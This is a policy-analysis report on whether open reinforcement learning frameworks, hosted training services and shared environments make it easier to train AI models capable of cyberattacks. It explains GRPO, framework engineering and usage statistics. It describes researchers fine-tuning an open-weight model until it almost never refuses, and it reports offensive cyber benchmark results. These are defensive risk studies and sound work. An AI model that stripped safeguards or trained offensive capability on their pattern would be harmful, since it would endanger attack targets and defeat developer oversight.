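# Open reinforcement learning tools and the barrier to training cyber-capable AI models

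## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL to improve how those models reason, write programs and operate computers. An RL framework is software that runs this process for a language model across many chips. Several organisations now give such frameworks away. The stated aim of inclusionAI's *AReaL*, a framework from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, is to help "everyone build their own AI agents easily and affordably". *Agent Lightning* (Potts, 2026) describes a 3,500-line Microsoft Research framework that connects an existing agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) to RL training without rebuilding the agent.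 People who lack chips can use a hosted training service, a company that runs the training on its own hardware with the customer's data, tasks and scoring.

Breaking into a computer is also a task that a program can score, so the spread of these tools raises the questions of whether it lets more people train models that can carry out cyberattacks and whether restricting the tools would slow the growth of that ability. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) warned that open models, abundant security data and cheap computing could together give even inexperienced attackers advanced capabilities. The warning was about fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in general, not RL in particular. Whether it is right depends largely on what "capabilities" means and on what inexperienced attackers lacked before.

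### The stages of training

A language model acquires its abilities in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from very large collections, which gives it a general command of language and broad knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates worked examples and picks up habits such as following instructions. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) refines the model's behaviour by scoring its outputs. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this sequence as standard.

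In preference tuning, the scores in the last stage reflect what people like, usually through a second model trained to predict human preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards, they come from a program that checks the outcome, for instance by running a test on code the model has written. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on RL training, writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), verifiable rewards have become the preferred method for drawing out reasoning ability. They suit security work well because many security tasks end in a result that a program can check.

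These stages differ greatly in cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use. Together, these findings make public RL tools interesting, because somebody who could never afford pretraining might still take a finished model and work on the last stage alone.

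That requires a starting model, which in practice is an open-weight one. An open-weight model is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and modify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' security skills since 2023, reports that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also explains that the developer of a closed model can limit misuse by watching how customers use it, banning some of them, or withdrawing the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses those options.

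RL also needs an environment, which consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the program that scores the attempt. Environments for security training often come from capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. CTFs began as contests for people. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI systems that simulate attacks to find weaknesses, and found that CTF platforms are now used both to test such systems and to train them by RL.

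### Using a model, removing its refusals, and training it

Talk of attackers "building" a malicious model often runs together three activities with very different requirements.

The simplest option is to use a model that is already capable. This takes no training, although the user may work on the software around the model, which gives it tools, keeps notes and divides up the work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compared published test results and found that adding such software made a bigger difference than moving to the next generation of models. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on the tools and instructions around one leading model raised its score on a set of security tasks by nearly ten percentage points, without any change to the model.

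Another activity is removing a model's refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo this with further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, before its release. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. They used RL, but they cite earlier work that got the same effect with supervised fine-tuning, and according to AISI's trends report, basic techniques can do it cheaply. Some open models hardly need this training, since safeguards did little to impede AISI's 2026 tests of recent ones.

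Unlike removing refusals, which changes what a model is willing to do, training for capability changes what it can do and might require an RL framework. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach skills, but Wallace and colleagues tried it briefly for security and found it minimally effective, so they relied on RL.

A model's test score can reflect both its skill and its willingness to answer. When Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss on biology, its results improved on many tests, partly because it had gained knowledge and partly because it had stopped refusing. The released version had scored zero on one set of questions because it declined to answer them. Researchers who report that training made a model better at attacks therefore have to state whether its skill or its willingness changed. The reverse mistake is to test a model as released and treat its score as the most it could achieve.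 The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open model for programming, acknowledges this gap, noting that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning.

### What counts as cyber-capable

A cyber-capable model here means one that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software and networks, or materially help someone do so. A model that only knows about security does not qualify. Amazon compared its Nova Premier model with the earlier Nova Pro on sets of security questions and forty public CTF challenges, and concluded in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) that Nova Premier's greater knowledge had not made it more capable of carrying out attacks.

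Capability beyond knowledge ranges from solving exercises, to finding flaws in real software, to completing an attack on a whole network unaided.

Most of the published evidence comes from exercises. AISI grades its exercises by the experience a person would need to complete them, from "technical non-expert" through apprentice (roughly one to three years in security) and practitioner (three to ten) to expert (more than ten). No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks.

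Such a score is limited evidence of how a model would perform against real systems. *PACEbench* (2025), a test designed to be more realistic, describes CTFs as having a "presumption of guilt" because the player knows from the start that the target is vulnerable, while an attacker facing a real system does not. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the challenges are isolated, that nobody defends the target, and that success means finding a planted string. It calls strong CTF performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" that a model would help in real operations. If a model was trained by RL, its training tasks may also closely resemble the test. He and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail score cannot distinguish real skill from adaptation to the benchmark.

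Finding flaws in real software is a less artificial task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability already useful to both attackers and defenders. But to use a flaw, an attacker still has to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of it), get into a network where the flawed program runs, and move from there to something valuable.

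To measure that longer sequence, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network where a person or model attempts a many-step attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the institute's two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The corporate range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

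An open-weight model's results at one of these degrees do not reliably predict its results at the next. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow tasks, but on the corporate range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models developed exploits that gave them full control of the target program in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 still completed the corporate range in one attempt out of ten.

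The most likely explanation is that the tests require different abilities. Chrome's engine is a hard target, and attacking it requires deep expertise in one specialty. The range has a route that its builders deliberately included, and completing it requires persistence through a long series of more ordinary steps. Wallace and colleagues offer a useful rule that poor scores on exercises and ranges are a strong sign that a model lacks key skills, though good scores do not guarantee that it is dangerous. However, a poor score is strong evidence only about the skills that the test measures.

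Finishing a range also does not show how a model would fare against a well-defended organisation. AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and they start after the attacker has gained a foothold. AISI interprets the Mythos result to mean that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, but not as evidence of whether it could do the same to a hardened network.

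### What counts as a barrier

The barrier to training a cyber-capable model is everything an actor must still supply to train one. Wallace and colleagues give a reasonable list of these requirements when they describe the adversary they set out to imitate. Their hypothetical attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch and so starts with the released one, but has technical expertise and strong RL infrastructure, can collect data in the relevant field, and can spend perhaps seven figures in dollars on computing.

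A public framework supplies part of the infrastructure on that list but little else. Environments, for instance, have to be obtained separately. Bugcrowd (2026), a security company, sells ready-made ones to AI developers and says that building equivalents typically takes years of engineering. That is a seller's claim about its own product, but the existence of the market suggests that a free framework had not met the need. A framework doesn't provide expertise either. Verma had working software and published methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each attempt against others at the same task), yet Verma's book describes many runs that collapsed. Verma writes that the know-how existed but was scattered across a dozen papers, none of which gave practitioners the steps in order.

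A tool therefore lowers the barrier for an actor only if not having it was part of what held that actor back. A free framework does little for a criminal group that has money and stolen credentials but nobody who understands machine learning. An intelligence service with its own engineers could write the software itself, so it gains only some convenience. The actor who gains most has the skill, the data and the budget, and lacked only the engineering. Finding out how many such actors exist, and how many of them mean harm, would take evidence other than download counts.

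### The argument in five premises

The claim that public RL tools are spreading the ability to attack, and that governments should therefore restrict them, rests on five premises:

1. Public frameworks do most of the engineering that RL for language models needs.
2. That engineering was what kept people out.
3. RL at a scale those people can afford makes a model materially better at attack.
4. They would do this in preference to using a model that someone else trained.
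5. A restriction would keep the tools, and substitutes for them, out of their hands.

The case for restriction needs all five premises. Premises 1 to 4 concern the barrier. These could all be true and still leave a government nothing to do if copies of the software are already widespread or a competent engineer can write a replacement.

The argument works only if "those people" means the same group in every premise from the second onward. That group must have been shut out by the engineering, be able to pay for training that makes a real difference, be inclined to train when a capable model is freely available, and be within reach of a restriction. It is easy to support each premise by thinking of a different group. Hobbyists lacked the engineering, well-funded laboratories can afford training on a scale that matters, and law-abiding companies would comply with a ban. None of these groups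 is obviously the attacker the argument is about.

Some premises also depend more than others on the level of capability in question. For the reasons above, better CTF scores would support the third premise only weakly. A trained model that could complete a network attack the starting model could not would be strong evidence for it. The fourth premise depends on what attackers can get without training a model. They have little reason to train one if the best model they can download or use through an account already does what they want.

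## How a reinforcement learning framework trains a language model

The argument's first premise is that public frameworks provide most of the engineering that RL for language models needs. A framework repeats the same training step many times in a run, so a single step shows what that engineering involves.

### One training step

Suppose a model is learning arithmetic from a collection of questions with known answers. One step goes like this:

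1. The framework draws a batch of questions, among them "What is 17 × 24?"
2. The generator, a copy of the model running on software for fast text production, answers each question several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.
3. A checking program scores every rollout. Those that end in 408 get 1 and the others get 0.
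4. The framework compares the scores within each group of rollouts and calculates an advantage for each one. The advantage is positive if the rollout did better than its group's average and negative if it did worse.
5. The trainer, another copy of the model, adjusts the parameters. Tokens from rollouts with positive advantages become more likely, and tokens from rollouts with negative advantages become less likely.
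6. The framework sends the new parameters to the generator, and the next step begins.

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open frameworks, describes nearly the same sequence in TRL, the company's own framework. A serious run generates many rollouts at each step. *DAPO* (2025), a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University that published its whole training system, used 512 mathematics problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 8,192 rollouts before the framework could draw the next batch.

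### The GRPO advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, now a standard way of calculating advantages when a program scores the answers. For rollout i in a group, the advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the rollout's score, mean(r) is the group's average score, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's scores spread around the average.

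If the model attempts 17 × 24 eight times and gets 408 twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If six of the eight had been correct, the correct ones would have got +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. GRPO therefore gives more weight to each rollout whose outcome is rarer in the group.

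In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so an attempt that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out gets credit for both. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, but that required another model to judge the steps.

When the trainer applies these advantages, a rule called clipping limits how far one update can move a token's probability. *DAPO* explains that, at the usual setting, an update can raise a token's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%, so training is slow to reinforce an unusual but successful choice. Many implementations also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

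GRPO is a simplified form of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict scores, and compares each attempt's score with the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which according to Hugging Face frees about half the memory on the training chips. But it needs many attempts at each task, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.

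### Why the starting model must already succeed sometimes

If all eight attempts at 17 × 24 fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. More generally, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong scores, the strength of a GRPO update on one task is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update is strongest when half the attempts succeed and falls to zero when all succeed or all fail.

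If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts, the chance is about 81% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time, 15% at a success rate of 1%, and 1.6% at 0.1%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the group would need nearly 1,700 attempts to have the same 81% chance, and if the model never succeeds, the chance is zero for any number of attempts.

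When a long task is scored only at the end, a model that rarely completes it gets little to learn from. If the task has ten steps and the model completes each one with an independent probability of 80%, it completes the whole task about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. A modest difference between two starting models can therefore determine whether one of them learns anything from the task.

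Bay and Yearick estimated how often groups carry no signal from records of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, attempting 215,608 mathematics problems 64 times each. With groups of 8 attempts, about 44% of the problems would produce no signal because the attempts would be all correct or all incorrect. With groups of 64, 17% still would. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems.

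Several techniques reduce the waste. *DAPO* discards groups in which every attempt has the same result and draws more problems until the batch is full. This saves the trainer useless work, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it tends to discard the hardest problems and concentrate training on those of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead has the model make more attempts at hard problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) found that *DAPO*'s approach has another drawback on problems the model usually fails, because it strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards the rare correct ones.

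None of these techniques helps with a training task that the model never solves, but the model can still improve at a final goal that it initially fails. *DAPO*'s starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored near zero on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, and reached 50% after training on other problems. A developer can therefore begin with tasks that the model sometimes solves and move to harder ones as it improves, if tasks of suitable difficulty exist. The developer also needs to keep finding new tasks, because the model learns nothing more from those it solves on every attempt. *DAPO* reports that the share of such problems grew steadily during training.

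### The engineering that a framework takes over

The GRPO calculation takes a few lines of code. Most of a framework's code runs the rest of the training loop on many chips without leaving them idle.

Generation usually takes the most time. Hugging Face estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model running on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, needs about 14 minutes to write 512 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each. At 32,000 tokens each, a length that reasoning models do reach, the same number of rollouts takes 3.7 hours. Eight chips would cut the longer job to about 28 minutes, but the framework must still wait for the slowest attempt in a group before it can calculate that group's advantages. Most frameworks use vLLM or SGLang for generation, two open-source programs that companies also use to serve finished models to customers. Much of a framework consists of connections between general-purpose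 programs like these.

A large model also has to be split across chips. *Optimization Opportunities in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Pesonen, 2025) describes the main methods. Data parallelism gives different examples to different chips, tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside each layer, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. The best arrangement for training is often poor for generation. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the framework verl, gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Training might split the model into eight parts, while generation may run faster with four copies, each split in two. The framework then has to rearrange the parameters at every step, which for a 70-billion-parameter model means moving 140 gigabytes each time.

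The generator and the trainer can share chips or use separate ones. Sharing requires less hardware, but the two must take turns. With separate chips, the generator can start on the next batch while the trainer is still learning from the last one, but its rollouts then come from a slightly earlier version of the model. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, notes that training tolerates some of this staleness but that overly stale samples harm learning. Frameworks therefore limit how far the generator can fall behind, discard rollouts that are too old, or give them less weight. Users with few chips can avoid much of the parameter transfer by training only a small add-on to the model, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In Hugging Face's example, the add-on for a model with about 7 billion parameters takes up about 50 megabytes.

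For tasks that involve tools, frameworks also use sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a program can run without affecting anything outside. A model learning to repair software needs somewhere to edit files and run tests, and each attempt needs its own sandbox so that it cannot interfere with the others. A batch the size of *DAPO*'s would require thousands of sandboxes. rLLM, an open-source framework from the University of California, Berkeley, can run them on the user's own machine or through cloud providers, and keeps some ready in advance to save start-up time. As an example of the scale a company can reach, Hugging Face cites MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose internal framework handled over a hundred thousand different agent set-ups and environments and processed millions of samples a day.

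In a multi-turn task, the model acts, reads the result, and acts again, perhaps for hours. The framework must record exactly which tokens the model produced and the probability it gave to each, since the trainer needs both. rLLM collects these by routing the agent's calls to the model through a gateway, so an existing agent needs little change. During a long attempt, new parameters may arrive before the model has finished. Some frameworks let the attempt finish before loading them, while others interrupt it and resume from the saved text with the updated model.

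Hardware failures are common enough in runs lasting days or weeks that recovery also matters. Eight of the sixteen frameworks in Hugging Face's survey rely on Ray, a general-purpose system that coordinates programs across many machines and can restart a component that crashes.

### How the main frameworks differ

TRL, the simplest of the well-known frameworks, finishes each stage before starting the next. Griggs and Moritz (2025), in *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs*, recommended it for text tasks without an environment and noted that it did not natively support multi-turn training in arbitrary environments. A student teaching a small model arithmetic would lose little by using it, but someone training an agent on long computer tasks would leave expensive chips idle and have to write much of the multi-turn support themselves.

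verl grew out of the difficulty of changing an RL method when its code is tangled up with the code for distributing the work. In its design, one central program describes the sequence of stages, and the chips that run each model coordinate their own calculations. A researcher can then alter the method without rewriting the distribution. Sheng and colleagues measured speeds between 1.5 and 20 times those of earlier systems, though these were the developers' own tests on their own framework.

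One of those earlier systems was OpenRLHF, whose main purpose was preference tuning. In Sheng and colleagues' comparison, it kept two copies of the model being trained, one for each stage, and placed each model on its own chips. A year later, Griggs and Moritz reported that it could also run both stages on the same chips or run them at the same time. Frameworks often become more alike in this way, as one project adopts what worked in another.

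The newer frameworks are designed more with agents in mind. SkyRL lets users choose, among other things, whether the stages share chips and which program generates the text. slime uses only SGLang for generation and Megatron for training, but lets users write their own procedure for producing rollouts. prime-rl, from the company Prime Intellect, always puts generation and training on separate chips and uses a simpler method of coordination than Ray. Prime Intellect's *PRIME-RL* page says that the framework can scale to more than 1,000 chips. NVIDIA's NeMo RL is designed with clearly separated components, so that users can replace one without affecting the others.

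Most entries in the table below come from Hugging Face's March 2026 survey. The entries for OpenRLHF, and most of those on intended use, come from Griggs and Moritz and are current as of September 2025. FSDP, DeepSpeed and Megatron are programs that split a model across chips during training, and Megatron is the fastest of them at large scale.

| Framework | Training software | Keeping generation and training in step | Intended use |
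|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face Trainer | The stages alternate | Preference tuning, reasoning |
| OpenRLHF | DeepSpeed | The stages alternate or overlap | Preference tuning |
| verl | FSDP or Megatron | Can overlap; reweights old rollouts | Preference tuning, reasoning, agents |
| SkyRL | FSDP or Megatron | Can overlap; holds back new rollouts when the generator is too far behind | Agents |
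| prime-rl | FSDP | Overlap; limits, discards and reweights old rollouts | Agents |
| slime | Megatron | Can overlap; reweights old rollouts | Agents |
| NeMo RL | FSDP or Megatron | Can overlap; discards rollouts past a set age | Preference tuning, reasoning, agents |

The choice of training software matters most for the largest open-weight models. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. To train one efficiently, a framework has to place different sub-networks on different chips. Hugging Face found that most of the frameworks it surveyed could not do this properly, but verl, slime, NeMo RL and prime-rl could, so public software is available for training very large models.

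### Libraries, services and collections of environments

People often use "RL tools" to mean any of three layers, each of which removes a different obstacle. A library, such as the frameworks above, saves the user the programming, but the user still has to pay for chips. A hosted training service also supplies the chips, splits the model across them, and handles recovery from failures. A shared collection of environments provides ready-made tasks for the model to practise on.

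The layers fit together closely. rLLM users can write an agent and a scoring function once, then change one setting to run the training with verl on their own machines or through the hosted services Tinker and Fireworks. rLLM also includes more than 60 ready-made task sets in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. Prime Intellect connects its framework, prime-rl, to the shared Environments Hub through a library called verifiers. According to *How to read an RL framework without believing its README* (2026), verifiers and prime-rl together cover everything from defining an environment to training the model.

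A person without chips or experience with distributed computing gains far more from a hosted service than from another free library. Someone who has both may gain most from a collection of environments, but only if its tasks resemble those the model is meant to learn. A developer with a large collection of mathematics problems would still have to build environments to train a model in accounting or chemistry.

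### What the user still has to supply

The first premise is largely right about the software. Users no longer have to write their own code for generation, distributed training, parameter transfer and crash recovery, work that once required a specialised team. They still have to install and configure these parts, and Hugging Face acknowledges that tracing faults through a system like Ray takes effort. Even with a perfectly reliable framework, they would still have to find a starting model that sometimes succeeds at the training tasks, and chips to run it on.

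The user also needs good tasks with sound scoring, which take work to prepare even in mathematics. *DAPO* built a set of 17,000 problems by gathering them from websites and competition pages, then using a language model to rewrite many of them so that every answer was a whole number, which a program could check reliably. A problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, became one that asked for the sum of the three numbers in that expression, 19. By contrast, the introductory example in rLLM's documentation compares the model's answer with the expected one character by character, so "408.0" would score zero if the expected answer were "408". That does no harm in a demonstration, but over thousands of training steps it would train the model to avoid a correct answer.

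Finally, somebody has to recognise when a run is going wrong and work out why. *DAPO* shows unusually clearly how much this judgement can improve results. With plain GRPO, Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME 2024, although DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. The team found several causes. The model's answers had become too alike, so it had stopped exploring. The scoring also penalised sound reasoning for running past the length limit, and removing that penalty alone raised the result to 36%. Further changes raised it to 50%. The team released its code and data, so others training models on similar problems can start with these corrections.

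Training on a different kind of task can fail in ways that those corrections do not address. *DAPO* recommends monitoring the length of the answers, the scores, and the variety in the model's choices throughout a run, because small changes in data or settings can produce large differences later. Rising scores are not enough to show that training is working, since in the paper's experiments the final score on the training problems was often only weakly correlated with accuracy on new ones. A framework can plot both the score and the accuracy, but the user has to decide whether to stop the run, change the tasks or keep paying for more steps.

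## How widely the tools have spread

Anyone with an internet connection can now download a working RL framework. It is harder to find out how many people have tried one, and harder still to find out how many have trained a strong model with one. The first premise, that frameworks do most of the engineering, would mean little if it were true only in demonstrations. Testing it requires looking at what people have done with the frameworks.

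### From preference tuning to agents

Before 2025, most public RL libraries were used for preference tuning. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) traces TRL back more than six years and describes how the demands on it changed. Early preference tuning used PPO, which needed rollouts and several models running together. Direct Preference Optimization, introduced in 2023, trained a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, so much of the RL machinery looked unnecessary for a while. GRPO and verifiable rewards then brought rollouts back.

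Software for large-scale RL already existed by then. According to verl's project page, a computer systems conference accepted the paper on verl's design in August 2024. In January 2025, ByteDance reported that an experimental model trained with verl had scored 70% on AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek released its R1 model the same month and described how RL had taught it to reason. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) lists R1's training software as in-house, so other groups had the method and the weights but needed their own software. Several used verl. TinyZero reproduced DeepSeek's method on reasoning tasks, Logic-RL did so with 2,000 small logic puzzles, and *DAPO* followed in March.

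Tan, Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February and DeepCoder, a programming model with 14 billion, in April. They published the data, code and training logs for both. In July they released rLLM, describing their mission as "to democratize RL post-training for general-purpose language agents". In May, another Berkeley group, NovaSky, released the first version of SkyRL, for multi-step work such as repairing software.

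Research grew just as fast. Pan counted 72 papers proposing a general RL training method for language models in the first quarter of 2025, and 386 in the first quarter of 2026. When a framework adopts a method, the median delay after publication is 30 days. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, reached TRL in three days and four other frameworks within the following week. But only 37 of the 1,598 methods Pan examined had reached any of seven leading frameworks. Methods tested on models with at least 30 billion parameters were more likely to be adopted. The most widely adopted methods mainly correct problems that appear in long or large runs, so someone who downloads a framework gets many of the fixes that matter at scale without reading hundreds of papers.

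### Rented training and shared environments

Thinking Machines, a San Francisco company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched its hosted training service, Tinker, on 1 October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers write their training programs as if for a single processor. Thinking Machines says they can switch from a small model to a large one by changing one word of their code. Tinker trains LoRA add-ons instead of whole models, which lets several customers share the same hardware.

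Tinker's early users included a Princeton team working on mathematical proofs, a chemistry group at Stanford, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that used RL on a model with 32 billion parameters. At first, Thinking Machines admitted people from a waiting list. It made the service generally available on 12 December and added Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). In July 2026 it released its own model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was promoting Inkling as easy to customise rather than as the strongest model available.

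Other developers soon copied Tinker's interface so that people could use it on their own chips. NovaSky published a first version five days after Tinker's launch, and by February 2026 SkyRL could run training programs written for Tinker. Google's *Introducing OpenRL* (2026) announced a similar project in June, and verl's developers released theirs in August. Google describes OpenRL as a research preview and says it is not an RL framework. OpenRL manages the chips and runs the training and generation, but the user writes the training loop and chooses the tasks and scoring. It supports only LoRA so far.

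Shared environments spread over the same period. Prime Intellect had opened its Environments Hub by early September 2025. In October, Meta and Hugging Face launched a similar collection, which Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) presented as a complement to frameworks such as TRL and verl. Prime Intellect then combined its Hub with rented training in a service called Lab, which opened to the public in February 2026 and left beta in May. By then, customers could train 14 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and they paid for the amount of text processed instead of reserving chips by the hour.

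Moonshot AI went further and released some of the infrastructure behind a leading model, Kimi K3. Along with the model's weights, it published fast routines for part of its calculations, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models, and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A related release, AgentENV, is the sandbox system that supported K3's RL training. Open Source For You reports that AgentENV gives each sandbox its own small virtual machine and that its licence lets anyone use and modify the code. AgentENV does not supply the tasks or train the model.

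### Who maintains the software

Chinese organisations maintain four of the seven frameworks in Pan's study. ByteDance created verl, Alibaba maintains ROLL, Z.ai and researchers at Tsinghua University developed slime, and Ant Group and Tsinghua develop AReaL. The American company NVIDIA maintains NeMo RL, and Hugging Face, a US-based company with French founders, maintains TRL. No company backs OpenRLHF. American organisations run most of the newer projects outside Pan's seven, including SkyRL, prime-rl, Tinker and OpenRL.

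Developers in different countries reuse one another's code. Berkeley's rLLM can train with verl, and NovaSky says that SkyRL uses code and lessons from verl, OpenRLHF and NeMo RL. Slime's developers list several frameworks that others have built on it, including ones by Alibaba's Accio team and the maintainers of vLLM, the text-generation program. In January 2026, ByteDance's verl moved to a separate project account on GitHub, where most of these teams publish their code.

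Outsiders also write much of verl's code. Of the 27 proposed changes Pan examined that brought recent training methods into verl, 26 came from people who had never before approved a change to the project. verl therefore depends much less on one company's staff than its origin suggests. At slime, by contrast, established maintainers wrote six of the seven equivalent changes.

### What the usage figures count

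Hugging Face published the following comparison on 31 March 2026. The download counts are monthly and come from PyPI, the public index most people use to install Python software. A GitHub star is a bookmark that any registered user can add.

| Tool | RL methods included | Downloads per month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | PPO, GRPO and others | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| torchtune | PPO | 370,900 | 5,700 |
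| Tinker | None ready-made; users assemble their own | 363,300 | 3,000 |
| verl | PPO, GRPO, DAPO and others | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | PPO, through TRL | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | PPO, GRPO and others | 3,600 | 9,200 |
| prime-rl | Similar to GRPO | Not available | 1,200 |

These download counts are poor estimates of how many people train models with RL. TRL also handles supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and the popular tools Unsloth and Axolotl install it as a component. Companies that test their software automatically may download the same library many times a day. torchtune had more than three times as many downloads as verl, even though it lacked GRPO and had gone 11 months without a new release. PyPI would also miss users who follow rLLM's installation instructions, which direct them to GitHub.

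GitHub stars reflect past interest in a tool. LLaMA-Factory had more than three times as many as verl, although it is mainly for fine-tuning with methods other than reinforcement learning. Neither downloads nor stars measure use on private machines, where Hugging Face acknowledges most TRL deployments run.

Finished models are better evidence, because each one required a completed training run. A TRL maintainer at Hugging Face wrote in 2026 that people had published more than 130,000 models trained with the library. But that total covers every training method in TRL and includes students' first experiments as well as useful products.

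Hosted services can count RL runs directly. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) reported more than 3,000 in the weeks before 10 February, and the company's *Releasing Lab* (2026) reported more than 10,000 by 7 May, from "hundreds" of users. If those figures are right, the average user made between ten and a hundred runs, which suggests that users were experimenting and adjusting rather than each producing a string of successful models. Some runs may have been very small, since the company's introductory example teaches a model with 0.8 billion parameters to reverse text. An investor's page for Prime Intellect lists over 6,000 customers, but that includes people who only rent chips or use its other products.

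In February 2026, Prime Intellect's Environments Hub had more than 1,000 environments from over 250 creators, and users had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. By November, the company's *Own Your Intelligence* put the number of environments above 2,500. These are the company's own figures, and they do not separate carefully tested environments from rough ones. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a Hugging Face article by an enthusiast who trained a model after trying the Hub, said the platform could intimidate newcomers because its instructions were scattered.

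Pan randomly sampled 150 papers from 2025 that proposed general methods no framework had adopted. Of the papers that reported model size, only 10% involved training a model with 30 billion parameters or more. So although a large and growing number of researchers can run RL experiments, most of the experiments involve fairly small models.

Pan examined 7,075 questions and discussions opened on the seven frameworks' public pages since January 2025 and found only 48 in which a user reported that training itself had gone wrong. Given how often runs collapsed for Verma and for the *DAPO* team, the likeliest explanation is that people fix or abandon bad runs without reporting them. Without those reports, there is no way to calculate what share of attempts succeed.

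Lists of adopters need similar care. verl's project page names 32 organisations that use or contribute to it, including Microsoft Research, Amazon, Moonshot and the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It also lists more than 70 projects by other teams, in fields from web search to robotics. But Pan found that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on an in-house system, and that Meituan did the same with its LongCat reasoning models. An organisation can use verl for research, or contribute code to it, without training its most important model on it.

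### Who has trained strong models with them

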